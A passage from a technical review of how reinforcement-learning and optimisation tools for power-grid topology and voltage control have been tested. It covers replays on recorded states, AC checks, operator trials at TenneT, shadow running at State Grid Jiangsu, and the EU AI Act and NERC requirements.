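The topology tools that have advanced furthest towards control-room use rely on search and optimisation. The reinforcement-learning agent with the best-documented test on live data controls voltage, and its published results are calculated rather than measured effects.

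### Replay on recorded states

In a replay, a power-flow program calculates what each proposed action would have done to a state that the control room recorded. The states include real substation layouts and outages, and combinations of weather and demand that occurred on the grid rather than in a scenario generator's output.

A record also includes the effects of the operators' actions. If they ordered redispatch at 9:00 to prevent an overload at 10:00, the overload is missing from the record, and an agent that does nothing at 10:00 looks competent. The tester has to remove such measures first. Replaying single states hides the consequences of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent opens a line at 10:00, the recorded state for 10:05 still has that line closed, so a test of a whole day has to carry the agent's switching forward and recalculate every later state.

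Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to a replay in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, a study with ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states. They trained a voltage-control agent on the operator's own model, which has about 21,000 buses, or 1,200 after merging those separated only by circuit breakers. They trained the agent with 20 single and double outages, then tested it on ten new ones in 5,000 scenarios. It cleared every voltage violation in one round of control.

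That is a much better result on unfamiliar outages than topology agents have had on the 14-substation grid, though the task may be easier. Despite the paper's title, all its tests were in simulation. The scenarios came from random changes to a base case, so none is a recorded day. The paper also doesn't compare the agent with a simple rule.

Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the network model, which operators worry about. They trained agents on models of the 14-bus and 200-bus networks with errors of up to 20% in the impedance of every line, then tested them on accurate models. The agents still controlled voltage well, although power losses rose. The researchers did not repeat this test on the New England model.

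The other experiment concerned equipment wear. On the 200-bus network, an agent with no incentive to spare the equipment adjusted all 17 voltage-regulating transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. Rewarding the agent for leaving equipment alone reduced the number of adjustments. An operator would quickly notice the frequent adjustments, but a score based only on voltage would not include them.

### Checks in the operator's own tools

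A topology that passes an N-1 security check with the fast DC approximation can fail the same check with the full AC equations. Elia Group, which owns the Belgian TSO Elia and the German TSO 50Hertz, has measured how often this happens with its own topology optimiser. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* describes the optimiser, which planners at two TSOs are now evaluating. It uses a genetic search, not reinforcement learning, that randomly changes and recombines candidate topologies and keeps the best one for each number of switching actions. The search uses the DC check, a slower program then repeats it with the AC equations, and a planner makes the final choice.

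The larger of the two test grids has 1,526 lines and transformers and 752 listed outages. In three minutes, the search evaluated 768,064 topologies on this grid and 512,128 on the smaller one.

On the smaller grid, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the AC check. About a quarter failed because the AC calculation showed no improvement in the overloads, or more overloaded lines than before, although the DC calculation had predicted an improvement. Many others failed because the AC power flow found no solution, and the developers suspect that voltage collapse is a major cause. The search probably makes the mismatch worse, because a program that picks the best-looking of half a million topologies will tend to pick those that the DC approximation makes look better than they are. A reinforcement-learning agent that trains with the DC setting could favour such topologies for the same reason.

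The topologies that passed were still useful. To measure overloads, the developers take each line's worst overload across the listed outages and add these up. The best topology cut this total from 1,269 to 160 MW on the larger grid and from 2,637 to 905 MW on the smaller one. Each result comes from one moment of one historical day, and the developers warn that other moments give very different results.

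On the larger grid, no single split or disconnection helped, but some combinations did, such as two splits together. Ranking actions one at a time, as RL2Grid does, could miss such pairs. An agent that may split only one substation per step would have to pass through a worse state first.

At this stage, the program also discards arrangements that the real switches can't produce. Operators of the smaller grid required that no new topology make the loss of a busbar more harmful than before. They would also probably reject the best topology, which uses two disconnections and two splits, because two disconnections alone reach 918 MW, only 13 MW more. The automatic check doesn't cover short-circuit currents or dynamic stability, so operators have to study them separately if they think it necessary.

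A learned agent that answers in a millisecond would save little time in day-ahead planning, which weakens speed as an argument for using one. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to choose a topology for the next day, and those in Belgium aim for less than 30. The optimiser has to finish within 15 minutes so that planners have time to review its proposals, and it spends seven of those minutes loading the grid model.

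### Trials with operators

TenneT's GridOptions is one of the few topology tools that researchers have tested with their users. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations on a congested part of the Dutch 110 kV grid, though De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova later gave the number as eight. The tool uses optimisation, not reinforcement learning. It calculates the flows for every permitted topology at each time step of the next day, with and without outages. A shortest-path algorithm then links topologies into plans for the whole day. TenneT's operational software runs an AC contingency check on the 20 to 30 remaining plans, and the operator compares them and decides.

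Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool in TenneT's control room with all eight senior operators who use it. The AI4REALNET project funded the work. Each operator did 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded hours and the switching actions that would relieve them. All eight finished, four of them without help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools was lower, at 69. Usability scored 92 and the operators reported almost no workload, but these two results come from only three people, two of whom the researchers had chosen because they did well on the tasks.

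None of the tasks included a bad suggestion. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing bad suggestions later. This case is the most important for safety because the operator is there to stop plans that should not go ahead. A trial could hide a few faulty plans among the good ones, such as plans based on a model with one switch in the wrong position, and count how many the operators accept. It could then repeat the test during a staged emergency, since the people in this study worked calmly on the next day's plan.

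RTE has worked on an assistant for its operators since at least 2020. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes a design in which operator and assistant exchange information, and leaves the first complete version to later work. AI4REALNET has since built software of this kind, called AINETUS. According to Bessa, it combines reinforcement-learning agents with an interface where operators can adopt or ignore their suggestions. It also tries to predict when an agent is about to fail, which the 2021 competition tested with its alarm budget.

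The project planned to install the components together on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026, and *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* (Jones, 2026) reports the public release in June. Neither step provides trial results. The study at TenneT tested GridOptions, so it provides no evidence about the learning agents in AINETUS. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a test protocol from AI4REALNET that covers robustness, safety and the division of work between people and AI. The project's 2026 power-grid competition, in which Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller placed in the top five, ran in Grid2Op, so it still belongs to the benchmark stage.

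Observing operators in the control room can also show what they would want from a faster tool. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked, then designed ways for them to work with an AI tool. In their design, after an unplanned outage, the operator first looks at the existing plan for that outage. The operator then tells the tool which region to consider and asks it to find, in less than five minutes, options that would also withstand a further outage.

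A fast agent could help here, but the benchmark agents take no such instructions. Designers could block all actions outside the chosen region, though they would then have to retest the agent with the remaining actions. Koster and colleagues have not yet tested their design in operation.

### Running alongside the control room

Grid Mind, a voltage-control agent from a research institute of the Chinese grid company State Grid, was first tried on the IEEE 14-bus network. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports promising results from tests in tens of thousands of scenarios.

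*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined that test and found that the agent had learned two sets of generator voltages that worked in every scenario. The test also never produced a low voltage. Even with every load at 120% of its usual level, the lowest voltage on the network was about 1.01 times nominal, far above the limit of 0.95. An engineer could have found such settings without machine learning, and the number of scenarios made the test look harder than it was.

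In November 2019, the group installed the next version, a soft actor-critic agent, in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports results for the city of Zhangjiagang, whose grid has 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators. Every five minutes, the agent received the current state of the grid and proposed voltage settings for the generators. A power-flow program then calculated the effect of those settings.

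The group collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. The agent gave valid settings for 99.41% of them and reduced line losses by an average of 3.6%. Voltage was outside its limits in 1,019 snapshots. The agent fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five.

An operator would need to know more about the 0.59%. It amounts to about 43 snapshots in 25 days' worth of data, or between one and two a day. Some may come from the agent's first 150 snapshots, when it was still learning. The six weeks should have produced about 12,000 snapshots, and the paper does not explain why only 7,249 appear. Training used only snapshots whose power flow had converged. If the results also exclude those that did not converge, they may be missing some of the most stressed states.

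The separate test set also has a problem. Diao and colleagues made additional copies of the data, shuffled them, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing, so most test snapshots would have an identical copy in the training data. Even without the copies, a random split would put snapshots from, say, 10:00 and 10:10 in the training set and the almost identical one from 10:05 in the test set. A fair test would use training data from one period and test data from a later one.

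Working with live data revealed difficulties that the 14-bus test could not. The group lists data quality, the connection to existing control-room software and coordination with human operators among them. But each episode was a single snapshot, and the stated objectives cover voltages and line flows in the grid's current state, not after a further outage.

Shadow running also takes a long time to produce evidence about rare mistakes. By the rule for zero failures, a year without a dangerous proposal would support only the claim that the agent makes fewer than three a year. The operator can learn more from that year by running the full contingency check on every proposal and recording how close each one came to a limit.

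### Advice that a person accepts or rejects

When TenneT first put GridOptions into use, the tool tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast rather than giving operators new plans every day. The full search took too long, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it. TenneT updates the shortlist less often, for example once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators.

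A learned agent would have difficulty working this way. Baidu's 2020 agent used some sequences that were too complex for operators to study easily. If a person has to approve each action, some actions will be delayed and others refused, whereas the benchmark simulator carries out every legal action immediately. In the example with three 55 MW lines, the agent had two steps to prevent the trip, so a redispatch approved after ten minutes would have come too late. Researchers could measure this effect in Grid2Op with little effort by delaying some of an agent's actions and rejecting others at random.

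*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a TSO's control room. TenneT's own later papers call it "one of the first". Software that proposes switching is much older. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a 1990 security program that used switching as a control measure inside a large utility's real-time system.

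Topology changes already save money in the United States. The grid operator MISO began a programme in 2023 that saved $113 million in congestion costs in 2025, according to a commissioner's statement in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's (FERC's) *Docket No. ER26-2592-000* (2026). *FERC approves SPP ‘topology optimization’ plan for cutting grid congestion* (Howland, 2026) reports that MISO had saved nearly $100 million more by August 2026.

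On 19 August 2026, FERC approved a similar plan from the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States. According to the commissioner's statement, the savings from SPP's 2018 pilot were $18–44 million a year. That is about 1–3% of SPP's congestion costs, which average more than $1.6 billion a year. Neither the statement nor Howland mentions a learning agent. The savings are good evidence that topology changes are worthwhile on very large grids, but they don't show how safely a reinforcement-learning agent would choose them.

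### Limited automatic action

At the last stage, the agent's actions are carried out without anyone reviewing them first. Diao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a pilot of this kind was under way, in which agents would switch capacitors and reactors to control voltage in a small zone. Their paper gives no results from the pilot.

A small zone makes a strong safety check possible, because the operator can add everything the agent can do to the contingency list as a possible fault. If the agent controls four capacitor banks, for example, there are only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of on and off. On a grid with 186 lines, checking each combination with all lines in service and with each line out takes 2,992 power-flow calculations, or about 30 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. If the grid stays within its limits in all of them, no single decision by the agent can break a limit in that state, however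 badly it has learned.

This check still depends on an accurate model, and the operator has to repeat it as demand changes. It does not cover an agent that switches the same bank on and off every few minutes, so the equipment also needs a fixed limit on how often it may switch. The method becomes impractical as the agent controls more equipment, because 20 capacitor banks have more than a million on-off combinations. An operator who wants an agent to control that much equipment has to rely on its record in the earlier stages.

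### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An agent that clears overloads in real time could well fit this description. A planning tool that only reduces redispatch costs is less clear-cut. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), which proposes language-model agents for TSOs' grid studies, takes the cautious view that AI for power grids must comply with the Act and therefore needs human oversight.

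The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to test it before use, against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. The system must withstand errors and faults, and the people who oversee it must be able to disregard its output or stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, which is another reason to test how operators respond to bad suggestions.

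The Act allows testing in real-world conditions but does not always require it, so simulation results can be part of the evidence. It sets no pass mark for a grid agent, and developers of systems in this category generally assess their own compliance. Researchers, including Tjhay and colleagues in 2025, have proposed ways to measure robustness, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues conclude that the Act and similar frameworks still need adapting to critical systems. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until December 2027 at the latest, so anyone planning a deployment needs to check which date is in force.

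In North America, the reliability body NERC writes mandatory standards for the companies that run the grid. The standards require transmission operators to assess the grid's condition, including what would happen after a fault, at least once every 30 minutes, and to staff their control desks with certified operators. A benchmark score does not meet either requirement, and both apply regardless of which software proposes an action.

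Under both NERC's standards and the EU's rules for grid operation, operators rely on simulation every day, because they can only find out what a fault would do by calculating it. But they run these calculations on a model of their own grid in its present condition, and must repeat them as that condition changes.
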